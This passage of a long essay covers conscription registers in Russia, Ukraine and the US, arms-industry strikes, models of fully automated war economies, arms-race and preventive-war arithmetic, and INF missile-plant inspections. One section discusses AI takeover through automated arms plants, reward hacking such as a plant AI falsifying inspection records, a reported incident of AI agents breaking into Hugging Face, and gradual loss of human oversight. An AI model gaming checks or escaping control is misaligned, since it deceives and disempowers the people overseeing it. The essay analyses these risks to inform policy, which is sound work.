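Men who were stopped are probably more likely to contact a rights group, so the true share stopped may be lower than one in three. Russia publishes no count of evaders that would allow a before-and-after comparison.

Some men may now be refusing after they are conscripted instead of before. Over four years, more than 85,000 people have used Get Lost's services, according to Meduza's *How to avoid military conscription and pressure to sign an army contract*. In March 2026, 101 conscripts asked the group for help in deserting. They made up 40 percent of all such requests, up from 10 to 15 percent a year earlier. Sverdlin blames pressure on conscripts to sign contracts that send them to the front. If the register also brings in more unwilling men, more will refuse once in uniform, when it is far more dangerous. Ignoring a mobilization summons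 is still not a crime in Russia, but desertion during mobilization can bring 20 years in prison.

### Ukraine's Reserve+

Ukraine built its register while defending itself against a larger army. It calls up men aged 25 to 60 and generally bars men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country. Volunteering fell during 2023, when recruitment offices still relied on slow, Soviet-style paper files. In May 2024 the defense ministry launched Reserve+, a phone app linked to a national military register called Oberih. The register covers more than six million people liable for service, according to *Apps at War* (Arnold, Roller and Zhyvogliad, 2026). Men use the app to correct their records, carry an electronic military ID, request a deferment or look for a particular posting. The app also notifies them when they are fined or become wanted (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Reserve+ expands its notification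 functionality*). It had more than four million users within a year, according to the ministry's *Reserve+ one year on*.

Arnold et al. are a poor source for a hostile view, since the ministry supplied data for their work and the German defense ministry funded it.

 

Their main claim is that fixed rules leave less room for an official's whim. Ukraine's handling of deferments supports this, because automation there protects men who have a legal reason not to serve. These men used to collect papers and queue at a recruitment office every 90 days. Since February 2026, software has extended 90 percent of deferments by checking state registers, with no application needed (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Automatic extension now applies to 90% of deferments for Ukrainians*).

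Draft evasion has continued in Ukraine. According to *Police investigated over 20,000 cases of draft evasion*, police had opened about 9,400 criminal cases by early 2024 and more than 20,000 by August 2026. The rate of new cases fell slightly, from roughly 400 a month before early 2024 to 350 a month after. Case counts also reflect police effort more than the extent of evasion. In April 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine faces surge in draft dodgers as conscription struggles deepen* quoted Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, as saying that about two million people were evading the draft, about a hundred times the number of cases.

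Requests from recruitment offices for police to find someone have risen sharply. An army spokesperson quoted in benborges.xyz's *Ukraine struggles to locate half a million draft dodgers amidst ongoing war* (2025) counted more than 500,000 people reported since 2022. *Since the beginning of the year, TCCs have transferred over 1.5 million* (2026) counts 1.5 million requests in 2026 alone, as of August. Better records make it easier to notice and report a missing man, so the increase doesn't prove that more men were hiding.

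Corruption has continued since the records moved online. Officials in Kherson charged $7,000 to falsify an entry in Oberih, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's acting police chief reveals scale of draft evasion investigations*. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, broke up a group selling a copy of Reserve+ that let its 4,000 users give themselves deferments for about $26 a month. The SSU says it also caught a recruitment official in Zhytomyr who took bribes to delete men from electronic wanted lists. In November 2026 the government ordered a check of the register's data on all men aged 17 to 60 (Костенко (2026), in *Кабмін доручив перевірити дані реєстру призовників щодо чоловіків 17–60 років*).

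Leaving Ukraine has also become less useful as a way to avoid service. Since July 31, 2026, first-time applicants for the EU's temporary protection have had to prove that they have met their military obligations or are exempt, and Reserve+, the app for Ukraine's draft register, counts as proof (*ЄС продовжує тимчасовий захист до 2028 року*, PMLP, Latvia's migration office).

### Automatic registration in the United States

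The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, but since 1980 it has required young men to register with the Selective Service System, which would run a draft. In 2024, roughly one in five eligible men had not registered. Failing to register is a felony, and although nobody has been prosecuted for it since 1986, it can disqualify a man from a federal job.

Under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, Selective Service will use federal records to register men aged 18 to 25, instead of requiring them to register themselves. The change takes effect on December 18, 2026. The agency sent draft rules to the White House for review in the spring of 2026.

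| | Russia | Ukraine | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| How men get on the register | Officials can add them from state files | State files and the men's own updates | From federal records, starting December 18, 2026 |
| Who is being called up | Conscripts aged 18 to 30; last mass call-up of reservists in 2022 | Mainly men aged 25 to 60 | Nobody |
| Penalty for ignoring a summons | Travel ban, then six automatic restrictions | Fines, wanted status, possible criminal case | No summonses to ignore |

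The American change is much milder than Russia's. Congress would still have to pass a law before anyone was drafted, and men could still claim to be conscientious objectors. Men who would have forgotten to register will also avoid a penalty. But men will no longer be able to protest by refusing to register, as hundreds of thousands did in the early 1980s. Harrison notes that Congress has debated registering women but has not done so.

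### What the Boeing strike stopped

Arms workers who refuse to work usually want better pay. On August 4, 2025, about 3,200 members of the machinists' union walked out of Boeing's defense plants in and around St. Louis, which build F-15 and F/A-18 fighters, T-7 training jets, MQ-25 tanker drones and guided-bomb kits. They rejected several offers and stayed out for 101 days. On November 13 they accepted a five-year contract with raises of 24 percent.

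The strike slowed production but did not stop it. Kenneth Wilsbach, the general nominated to lead the Air Force, told the Senate that it had delayed deliveries of the new F-15EX. The MQ-25's first flight slipped from 2025 into 2026, but that program was already years late, so it is unclear how much the strike contributed. Boeing continued production with managers and nonunion staff, and in September it began hiring permanent replacements. The government could have asked a court to halt the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but it did not.

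The machinists did not object to the jets or to whom they might bomb, and they went back once the terms improved. Their strike shows how much bargaining power skilled workers have in peacetime, when a late fighter is only an inconvenience, but it does not show that workers could stop a war. Their power comes from being hard to replace, and automation would change that. Supervisors could probably keep a plant like Camden, with its "very few operators", running through a walkout. But if a plant depended on a handful of technicians nobody else could stand in for, those technicians would have more leverage than 3,200 machinists.

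### Dockworkers who would not load arms

Dockworkers have refused to handle some cargoes for political reasons. In June 2025, dockers at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, would not load 14 tonnes of links for machine-gun ammunition belts bound for Haifa, and the ship left without the cargo. Greek dockers at Piraeus blocked a shipment of military steel in July. In September the port of Ravenna in Italy turned away two trucks of explosives headed for Israel after the mayor and regional president objected. Sweden's dockworkers' union held a short blockade of military trade with Israel in February, and a terminal in Gothenburg dismissed the union's deputy chair.

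These refusals stopped individual shipments but did not noticeably reduce Israel's supply, most of which came from the United States. Israel's defense ministry said in May 2025 that 800 planes and 140 ships had brought more than 90,000 tons of military equipment since the war in Gaza began. The cargo at Fos was about one six-thousandth of that. A buyer can also send the next load through another port. The dockers' larger effect was probably political, since each refusal brought evening news coverage to an export few people had heard of.

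The most famous case is that of the ship *Jolly George*. In May 1920, London dockers found crates marked as munitions for Poland, which had just invaded Soviet-held Ukraine, and refused to load them. The coal loaders refused to fuel the ship, and it sailed without the arms. Poland went on fighting with weapons from France and elsewhere. In August, with the Red Army near Warsaw, British unions threatened a general strike if Britain entered the war. Britain stayed out, though the prime minister, David Lloyd George, did not much want to intervene anyway. Poland then won the battle of Warsaw without British troops.

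At container terminals with remote-controlled cranes and driverless carts, like the newest ones in Rotterdam, far fewer workers have the chance to notice an arms shipment and refuse to load it.

### Why needing people may restrain rulers

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who must fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one if the decision is theirs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues more broadly that governments have always needed taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has kept them accountable. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Two expansions of the vote give the argument some support. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions, and the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while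 it was drafting men for Vietnam who were too young to vote.

Research on public opinion supports part of the argument. John Mueller found in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. On that pattern, support falls as much between 1,000 and 10,000 casualties as between 10,000 and 100,000, so each early casualty reduces support more than each later one. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler replied in 2005 that Americans will accept heavy losses if they expect to win.

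Conscription seems to have its own effect on support for war. In survey experiments published in 2011, Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that Americans were less willing to support a war that involved a draft, mainly because they or people close to them might have to serve. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker studied the 1969 lottery that ranked young men for the Vietnam draft by birthday. Among college-bound men, those with numbers likely to be called turned more strongly against the war than those with safe numbers, and some of the political change lasted for decades. The comparison is unusually clean because the numbers were assigned at random.

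If soldiers' deaths make war unpopular, replacing soldiers with machines should make wars easier to start. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect this to cause more wars, including small clashes between major powers that could escalate. They worry that the effect will worsen as the weapons improve, even if each war kills fewer people, and they want armies to keep a substantial human presence on the battlefield. They argue from past patterns and do not measure how autonomous weapons have changed any government's decision to fight.

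### Wars fought despite the need for people

The largest wars of the last century are a problem for the argument, because governments needed more people for them than for any others. The powers of the First World War mobilized some 65 million men. A mass draft also gives a government a ready supply of cheap soldiers. Jeffrey Pickering's *Dangerous Drafts?* (2011), which covers 1946 to 2001, found that states with conscript armies used force abroad more often than states with volunteer armies. Countries with dangerous neighbors are more likely to have a draft, so the draft may not be the cause. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on ordinary citizens generally keeps a country out of wars.

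Refusal had more effect once wars had begun. In 1917 soldiers in about half of the French army's divisions mutinied. Most of them held their trenches and refused only to attack, and the new commander, Philippe Pétain, put off large offensives and gave the men more leave. In Russia that year, soldiers in Petrograd joined striking workers instead of shooting them, the tsar fell, and the army had largely collapsed by autumn. In October 1918 German sailors refused to go on a last mission against the British fleet, and their revolt helped end the war within two weeks. All three refusals came after years of heavy losses, when the men had stopped believing that another attack would help.

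Russia since 2022 fits this pattern. The need for soldiers did not prevent the invasion, and heavy losses have not ended it, but the need has changed who fights. Putin has avoided a second mass mobilization, and the state has instead looked for men with less power to refuse. It has recruited prisoners under formal contracts since 2023 and people awaiting trial since March 2024. Since November 2025, most foreign men aged 18 to 65 who want residency or citizenship have had to serve or prove that they are medically unfit. The Alabuga drone plant also relies on workers with less power to refuse. Even without robots, a government can greatly reduce its dependence on willing citizens.

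### Easing scarcity without removing refusal

Ukraine's case suggests that not every labor-saving machine threatens peace. Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia, and a robot that carries ammunition to a trench, or a shell-filling line that runs overnight with a small crew, helps it hold out without drafting younger men. The remaining soldiers and workers can still refuse to take part.

Harrison's finding that uncrewed aircraft need as many people as crewed ones suggests that even heavy automation leaves a government dependent on others. Because there is no pilot aboard to tire, the military flies these aircraft longer and more often, which creates more work on the ground. But most of the people doing that work are far from the fighting. A government that switches to drones may need just as many staff but have far fewer of them killed, avoiding much of the public grief that turned Americans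 against the wars in Korea and Vietnam. The technicians would be hard to replace and could still refuse to work, but they would have less reason to.

Russia's draft register works only by making it harder to refuse service. It doesn't enlarge the pool of possible soldiers or reduce the labor needed at the front. A strike ban at an arms plant has the same effect on workers. Such measures can help a defender too, and Ukraine's travel ban is harsher than Russia's because it covers nearly every man of military age. Outsiders can reasonably judge that a country fighting off an invasion has a better claim to compel its citizens than the invader does. But the loss of the freedom to refuse still matters, since a government may keep these powers after the emergency that justified them.

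Much depends on whether conscripts still have a lawful way to refuse. Russia's constitution promises alternative civilian service to men who object to fighting, and in November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that a man who had already done such service could do it again under mobilization. But no law sets out how this would work, and in July 2024 parliament rejected a bill that would have set the rules. In 2026 lawmakers moved to stop court appeals from automatically delaying a conscript's deployment. A conscription register can apply exemptions as quickly as penalties, as Ukraine's automatic deferments show, so it could also suspend every penalty until a court had ruled.

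## Models of a fully automated war economy

Governments still need soldiers, even conscripts who have no way to refuse. Several researchers have worked out what might happen if machines could do every job in the economy, including making more machines, and governments no longer needed workers or soldiers. Nobody has built such an economy, and the Texas plant that has yet to make a usable shell is a long way from one, so the projections rest on calculations from today's factories.

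### How fast machines could copy themselves

Binder assumes an AI that can do any job a person can do at a computer, at a competitive cost. Such a system could also run machinery, because people have done skilled physical work through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Robot labor would then be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

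After that, output could grow only as fast as factories, machines and power plants could produce more of themselves. To estimate this rate, Binder uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminum. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project American steel needs for 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union. The 2017 American tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

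The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Output can go to materials used up in production, to replacing worn-out equipment, to new equipment, or to consumption and exports. Binder sets consumption and exports to zero, so all output left after materials and replacements becomes new equipment. The calculation then gives the mix of industries that can all grow together at the highest rate without any running short of another's product.

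A one-sector illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an economy makes a single good, which serves both as material and as equipment. Then:

growth = (1 − materials share) / capital per unit of output − depreciation

Suppose half of output is used up as materials and the rest becomes new equipment, each unit of yearly output needs 0.6 units of equipment, and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.5/0.6 − 0.1, or about 0.73 a year, and doubles about every 11 months (0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.73). The formula has no separate term for labor because the robots count as equipment. Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be nobody to staff new factories, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

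Binder also gets a doubling time of about a year with the full tables. Binder's technical paper *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* adds one complication at a time. Each row of the table below includes the complications from the rows above it.

| Added to the model | Doubling time in years, plants run as now | Doubling time in years, plants staffed nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
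| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Time to build and install equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row matters most. Robots are a minor cost, but a society that raises its living standards as it grows takes two or three years to double its output.

These estimates assume 2017 production methods, which suit expensive human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* lets each industry choose methods, including old ones, that suit cheap robots. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery can be a better choice than a modern mill with five workers and far more machinery. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months, though Binder considers several of the underlying assumptions uncertain.

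### Slow first years, and weapons last

To grow as fast as possible, the American economy would have to raise machinery from 1.1 to about 17 percent of its output and metals from 0.6 to nearly 7 percent. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models this shift year by year while holding consumption at its present level. Every industry needs electricity, which is slow to expand. Electricity output takes between 2.4 and 4.3 years to double, depending on how hard plants run, and only another year and a half to two years to double again. With construction delays and ordinary saving, the first doubling takes four or five years. Binder expects an arms race to raise saving, because rivals that reinvest more soon outgrow the others.

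The same model has an uncomfortable implication for arms control. A planner who wants to make as much of a product as possible by a distant date should first expand machinery, metals and power, and switch to making the product only near the end. This holds for shoes and should hold for missiles, which, unlike machine tools, add nothing to later production.

Suppose two equal rivals each have the one-sector economy, and one puts a fifth of its output into weapons from the start. Its growth falls to (1 − 0.5 − 0.2)/0.6 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year, and its output doubles in about 21 months. The other makes no weapons for two years, and its output reaches 4.3 times its starting level, compared with 2.2 times for the armed state. If it then stops expanding and puts all the output it doesn't need for materials and repairs into weapons, its stockpile overtakes its rival's in about five months.

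Real factories can't switch to making weapons overnight, as Detroit found in 1942, so the unarmed state would be vulnerable for two years. But an observer who counted only weapons would see nothing wrong until the switch began.

### What a head start is worth

Binder points out that when economies double every year, a two-year lead means four times the rival's output. The ratio stays at four as long as both keep growing at that rate, but the absolute gap widens.

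A fourfold lead in output depends on the leader having passed the slow early phase. If the first doubling takes four years, a two-year lead gives only about 1.4 times the output. A fourfold lead also depends on the two economies starting at the same size, and China already has far more factories and robots than the United States. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial race.

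### People directed by AI, then robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect growth to start before robots are ready, with AI first directing human workers. Each worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone, and the software would give advice in real time and coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains: about twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. The product is twelve, which they round to about ten.

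A tenfold increase in output looks too high for arms plants. The threefold gain assumes that AI can raise an average firm to the level of the best ones. Binder's third paper finds that a leading plant in a typical industry gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than an average plant. It attributes only a third of that gap to things AI could fix, such as poor management, which would mean a gain of roughly 17 percent. Making ten times as many shells would also take ten times as much steel and explosive. This stage still depends on workers who can strike, although the cameras would make it easier to catch anyone deliberately working slowly.

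In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers and make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturing added value worth about half of its plant and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They think AI control could cut this to a year or less. They also calculate that a $100,000 humanoid robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this estimate because new factories cost more than existing ones, then shorten it because AI would replace the engineers, and again arrive at about a year.

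In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also put the payback time at under six months. They add that outside investment could let the number of robots grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow, at least until the market was full.

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method they use. They call their paper a rough research note. For comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up with practice, and the robots to multiply twice as fast after one to five doublings. Their third stage, in which tiny machines build almost anything, is too speculative to plan for.

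### Richardson's equations for an arms race

Growth models describe what a state could build, and an arms race also depends on how its rival responds. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described that response with two equations. If x and y are the arms of two rival states, then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which one state's arms grow. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and g and h represent grievances that would lead it to arm even if the other were unarmed.

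When neither state's stock is changing, the first state holds k/a units for each unit its rival has, plus a constant, and the second holds l/b units for each of the first's. If one side adds a unit, its rival's response leads it to add another (k/a) × (l/b) units, and each later round is multiplied by the same factor. The responses shrink and the race settles if that product is below 1, which is the same as ab > kl, and they grow without limit if ab < kl. The same rule applied to the two fuel stocks that each followed the other.

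If a = b = 0.3 and k = l = 0.2 per year, then ab (0.09) is greater than kl (0.04) and the race settles. With grievances of 1 on each side, both states stop at 10 units. If automation then reduces the money and labor needed to make weapons so much that a and b fall by half, to 0.15, ab drops to 0.0225. This is below kl, so the race escalates without limit even though neither state has become more hostile or quicker to react.

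The arms race runs away slowly, however, with the two stocks eventually growing at k − a, or 5 percent a year, and doubling about every 14 years. If automation also let each state react twice as fast, with k = l = 0.4, the stocks would grow 25 percent a year and double in under three years. Lighter burdens are therefore much more dangerous when combined with faster reactions.

The economist Ron Smith explains the model's weaknesses in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020). Richardson did not specify whether x and y are money, missiles or hostility, and cheaper weapons would make spending and missile counts diverge. The meaning of a and b is just as unclear. If they stand for economic exhaustion, automation should lower them, but if they stand for slow bureaucracies, cheaper weapons may barely change them.

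The equations also leave out budgets and strategy. Richardson said they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Arms makers and officials pushing their own programs at home could equally produce exponential growth, with no reaction to a rival. Three states can have a runaway arms race even if each pair would be stable on its own, which is a concern because the United States, China and Russia all watch each other.

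Richardson fitted the model to the two European alliances' military spending from 1908 to 1914, but later statistical work has found little evidence that rivals react to each other's spending in the stable way it assumes. The strongest evidence came from India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997, though the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both tested nuclear weapons. The example above therefore shows how cheaper arms could make an arms race unstable, but its numbers are not a forecast of a real one.

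### When a declining state would rather fight now

A runaway race can end in bankruptcy or stalemate as well as war. Treating war as failed bargaining helps show when such a race gives one side a reason to attack. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that war is destructive, so there should always be a peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is a commitment problem. Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of commitment problem, including preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before it grows stronger.

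The condition follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose two equal states dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 and give the remaining 80 to the winner. Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 to each, so peace saves 20 that they could share. Suppose one of them is automating its industry and will have a chance p of winning next year. It could then take 80p by force, and nobody would believe a promise to accept less. The most the other state can count on keeping is 100 − 80p. It does better to attack now if

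40 > 100 − 80p, which means p > 0.75.

In general, a state gains from a preventive war if the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the value that would survive the war, is greater than the value the war would destroy. Here the product is (0.75 − 0.5) × 80 = 20.

This is a strict test, because it assumes that the stronger state will later leave its rival everything it could not take by force. If it instead offers only what the weaker state could expect from fighting, 80(1 − p), plus all of the current year's benefits, worth 5, the weaker state attacks when 40 > 5 + 80(1 − p), or when p exceeds about 56 percent. The danger therefore depends heavily on how the stronger state would behave, and a state with a record of imposing harsh terms on weaker neighbors gives its rivals more reason to strike early.

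If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' weapons, a fourfold lead raises that chance from 50 to 80 percent, which passes even the strict test of a 25-point rise. A twofold lead raises it to 67 percent and fails. If the lead is twofold after one year and fourfold after two, the chance rises by 17 points and then by 13, so neither step passes. The most dangerous pattern is for a state to expand its civilian industry quietly and then convert it to weapons production, because most of the change in military power arrives at once.

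A state's share of weapons is only a rough guide to whether it will win, as Russia and Ukraine have shown by multiplying their drones without either side winning. Powell raises a further doubt in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, noting that the shift in power required to cause conflict seems very large, and that states can usually offset part of it by moving resources from consumption to arms. A rival with its own robot factories could do this faster than any state in the past, but one without them could do very little, so an uneven spread of automation is more dangerous than automation everywhere.

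War happens in the example even though everyone knows all the numbers. Better information can't solve the problem if the accurate forecast is the alarming one.

In Powell's account, a state may also go to war because arming forever would cost more than eliminating the threat. Automation would weaken that motive. If permanent deterrence would cost 25 and destroying the threat would cost 20, the state attacks, but if robots cut the cost of deterrence to 10, it does better to keep deterring. Cheaper weapons can thus drive Richardson's arms race out of control and also remove one reason to end it by force.

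### Arms plants that escape human control

In both models, governments control the factories. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. An AI system that wanted weapons today would have to persuade, pay or deceive people to make and move them. An automated arms industry would do without many of those people, who can refuse to help an AI just as they can refuse to help a government.

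Developers train AI systems by rewarding results that stand in for what they want, and the systems often find other ways to earn the reward. Suppose an arms plant's software is rewarded for shells that pass inspection. It could raise its score by changing the inspection records, and the army would discover the defects when shells burst in the barrel. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn rewards, including the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored.

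Humans could also lose control gradually without any system breaking a rule. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this gradual transfer of power as a separate risk from a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. In an arms race, suppose a rival's factories can change a missile's design overnight, while a human review of each change takes a week. Officials might cut the review to a day, then review only a sample of changes, and eventually approve whatever the software recommends because nobody on the staff can judge it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also treats this kind of gradual loss of control as a threat to national security.

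Outsiders can shut down an ordinary munitions plant by cutting off its supply of fuzes. In Binder's scenario, the automated sector needs neither human workers nor anything from the rest of the economy, so this safeguard disappears. A government could preserve it by having people do some essential step, such as making fuzes or releasing explosives. Binder's reasoning suggests that this would limit production only modestly for some time. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before more workers were needed. But a rival might automate the last step to gain speed, and a system capable of running a whole industry might also find another supplier.

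Experts disagree about how likely AI systems are to seek power. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep people able to stop production at weapons plants, even if they no longer do most of the work.

### What could slow the growth

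Some tasks may resist automation for a long time. Economists call them weak links because they limit output the way a slow supplier does. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that weak links would restrain explosive growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) similarly concludes that, even with unlimited computing power, people would keep jobs if a single essential physical task remained impossible to automate.

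Binder argues that freed workers can fill the gaps, which is persuasive for simple tasks but less so for arms. A submarine yard short of nuclear-qualified welders cannot replace them with laid-off accountants in a month. A shortage of a single product could also limit output, but Binder's technical papers divide the economy into 398 sectors, and a sector average can hide such a shortage. When a reader asked whether advanced chip plants would hold back growth, Binder doubted it but conceded that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector. A shortage of seekers or rocket motors from a single supplier would be even harder to detect.

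Construction takes time. In the one-sector illustration, a delay reduces the growth rate because equipment under construction produces nothing:

growth = (0.5/0.6) × e^(−growth × delay) − 0.1

Binder puts the effective delay at about half the building time, because a factory absorbs materials gradually. If plants took 15 months to build, as Rheinmetall's did before test production, the doubling time would rise from 11 months to about 16. If they took four years, roughly Mesquite's schedule, the doubling time would be a little over two years. Delays of this size would slow growth but not stop it. These estimates leave out plant failures, because the formula treats every plant as working when it opens.

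Raw material shortages seem less likely to limit growth for the world as a whole than for a single country at war. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of American output, so even expensive ore would do little economic damage. Copper is the most worrying metal, but aluminum can replace it in many uses. Oil would run short by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. With plants staffed nonstop, switching to solar or nuclear power at projected 2030 costs would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about ten months to about a year and a half. But Binder's model leaves out foreign trade. A country that relies on a rival for nearly all its magnets could have all the robots it wanted and still be unable to build drone motors.

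Robot numbers could also reach a limit. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes robot populations that keep multiplying from those that can replace themselves but level off as growth becomes harder. Today's robots have reached neither stage, because human-run factories make them all. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* accepts that AI will greatly accelerate science and technology, but its growth forecasts are orders of magnitude lower. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and the analyses are best read as showing that full automation would remove a limit on arms production that has held through every past war.

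### Deterrence, sabotage or an early agreement

A rising state might gain a fourfold lead and still face no preventive war, because both it and its rival have nuclear weapons. In the arithmetic above, a war that destroys more than a third of what the states dispute fails the strict test, even if the rising state would otherwise become certain to win. A war fails the looser test only if it destroys more than nine-tenths, which a full nuclear exchange could do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and a robot factory making cars would look harmless.

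They also warn that either might run the risk, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it expected to lose everything. Nuclear deterrence would weaken if a rival could build enough interceptors to stop a retaliatory strike, or if AI could find submarines and mobile launchers. Fearon argues that the other side could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome.

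Sabotage is a smaller step than war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to disrupt the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme, with strikes on data centers. A similar threat against automated industry would be most effective early, when a few plants make the machine tools and robots on which all the others depend. A rival would therefore have a reason to act during the slow first years, but the victim might treat an attack on its factories as war. Earlier proposals for preventive attacks were not carried out. Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

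Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation and argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Richardson's equations give some support to acting early. When arms are cheap enough for the race to be unstable, both sides disarm if their stocks are low and they feel goodwill toward each other (negative grievances in the model), but they keep building if their stocks are high, whatever their feelings. An agreement reached before the build-up could therefore work even if the same agreement would fail ten years later.

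Binder doubts that any ban on automated industry would last, because a country that broke it would become vastly richer within a few years. A narrower agreement that limited only the use of that industry to make arms would require less of its members. It would also have some time to work, because a country automating its economy has to expand its machinery and metals industries enormously before it can produce weapons on a new scale, and those industries are hard to hide.

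## Inspectors at missile factory gates, 1988 to 2009

An agreement to limit the arms that automated industry produces would need some way to check what factories make. Inspectors did this for more than 21 years by living outside a missile plant and examining what came out. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union each station inspectors at one plant in the other country. Neither country had opened an arms plant to round-the-clock inspection before.

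The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them under each other's inspection. They also had to make sure that neither built replacements.

### Why a ban on one missile meant watching another

The Soviet missile that most worried Washington was the two-stage, truck-mounted SS-20. The Soviet Union assembled it at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. The same plant was still assembling the SS-25, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty allowed. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American history posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters in the SS-20 and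 3.07 meters in the SS-25.

Satellites could not measure a 20-centimeter difference inside a sealed canister, and truck-mounted missiles are hard to find once they leave the factory. Legal SS-25 shipments could therefore have hidden a new SS-20 force. In *The INF Treaty*, Roland Lajoie, then head of the US inspection agency, told an audience that the Americans even worried about a "missile inside of a missile", an SS-20 in a sleeve made to look like an SS-25. He conceded that the one Soviet plant with 30 Americans stationed outside was an unlikely place to cheat.

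The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, but the Soviet Union wanted equal access. It chose a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, the main American ballistic missile under the ban.

| | Votkinsk, Russia | Magna, Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | American, 1988 to 2009 | Soviet, then Russian, 1988 to 2001 |
| Banned product made there earlier | SS-20, SS-12 and SS-23 missiles | Pershing II motors |
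| Length of fence | 4.7 km | About 3.2 km |
| Estimated set-up cost to the United States | $45–50 million | $105–110 million |
| Estimated yearly cost to the United States | $10–20 million | $20–30 million |

The cost estimates, in 1990 dollars, come from the Congressional Budget Office (1990), in *Costs of Treaty Verification and Compliance*.

### What the inspectors did

Each side could post up to 30 inspectors for up to 13 years. They could not enter the plant. The treaty's inspection protocol, also on the Federation of American Scientists site, sets out how they were to check what left it:

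1. Large loads had to use one main gate. The plant could have at most two other exits, which the inspectors watched with sensors, and aircraft could land inside the fence only in an emergency.
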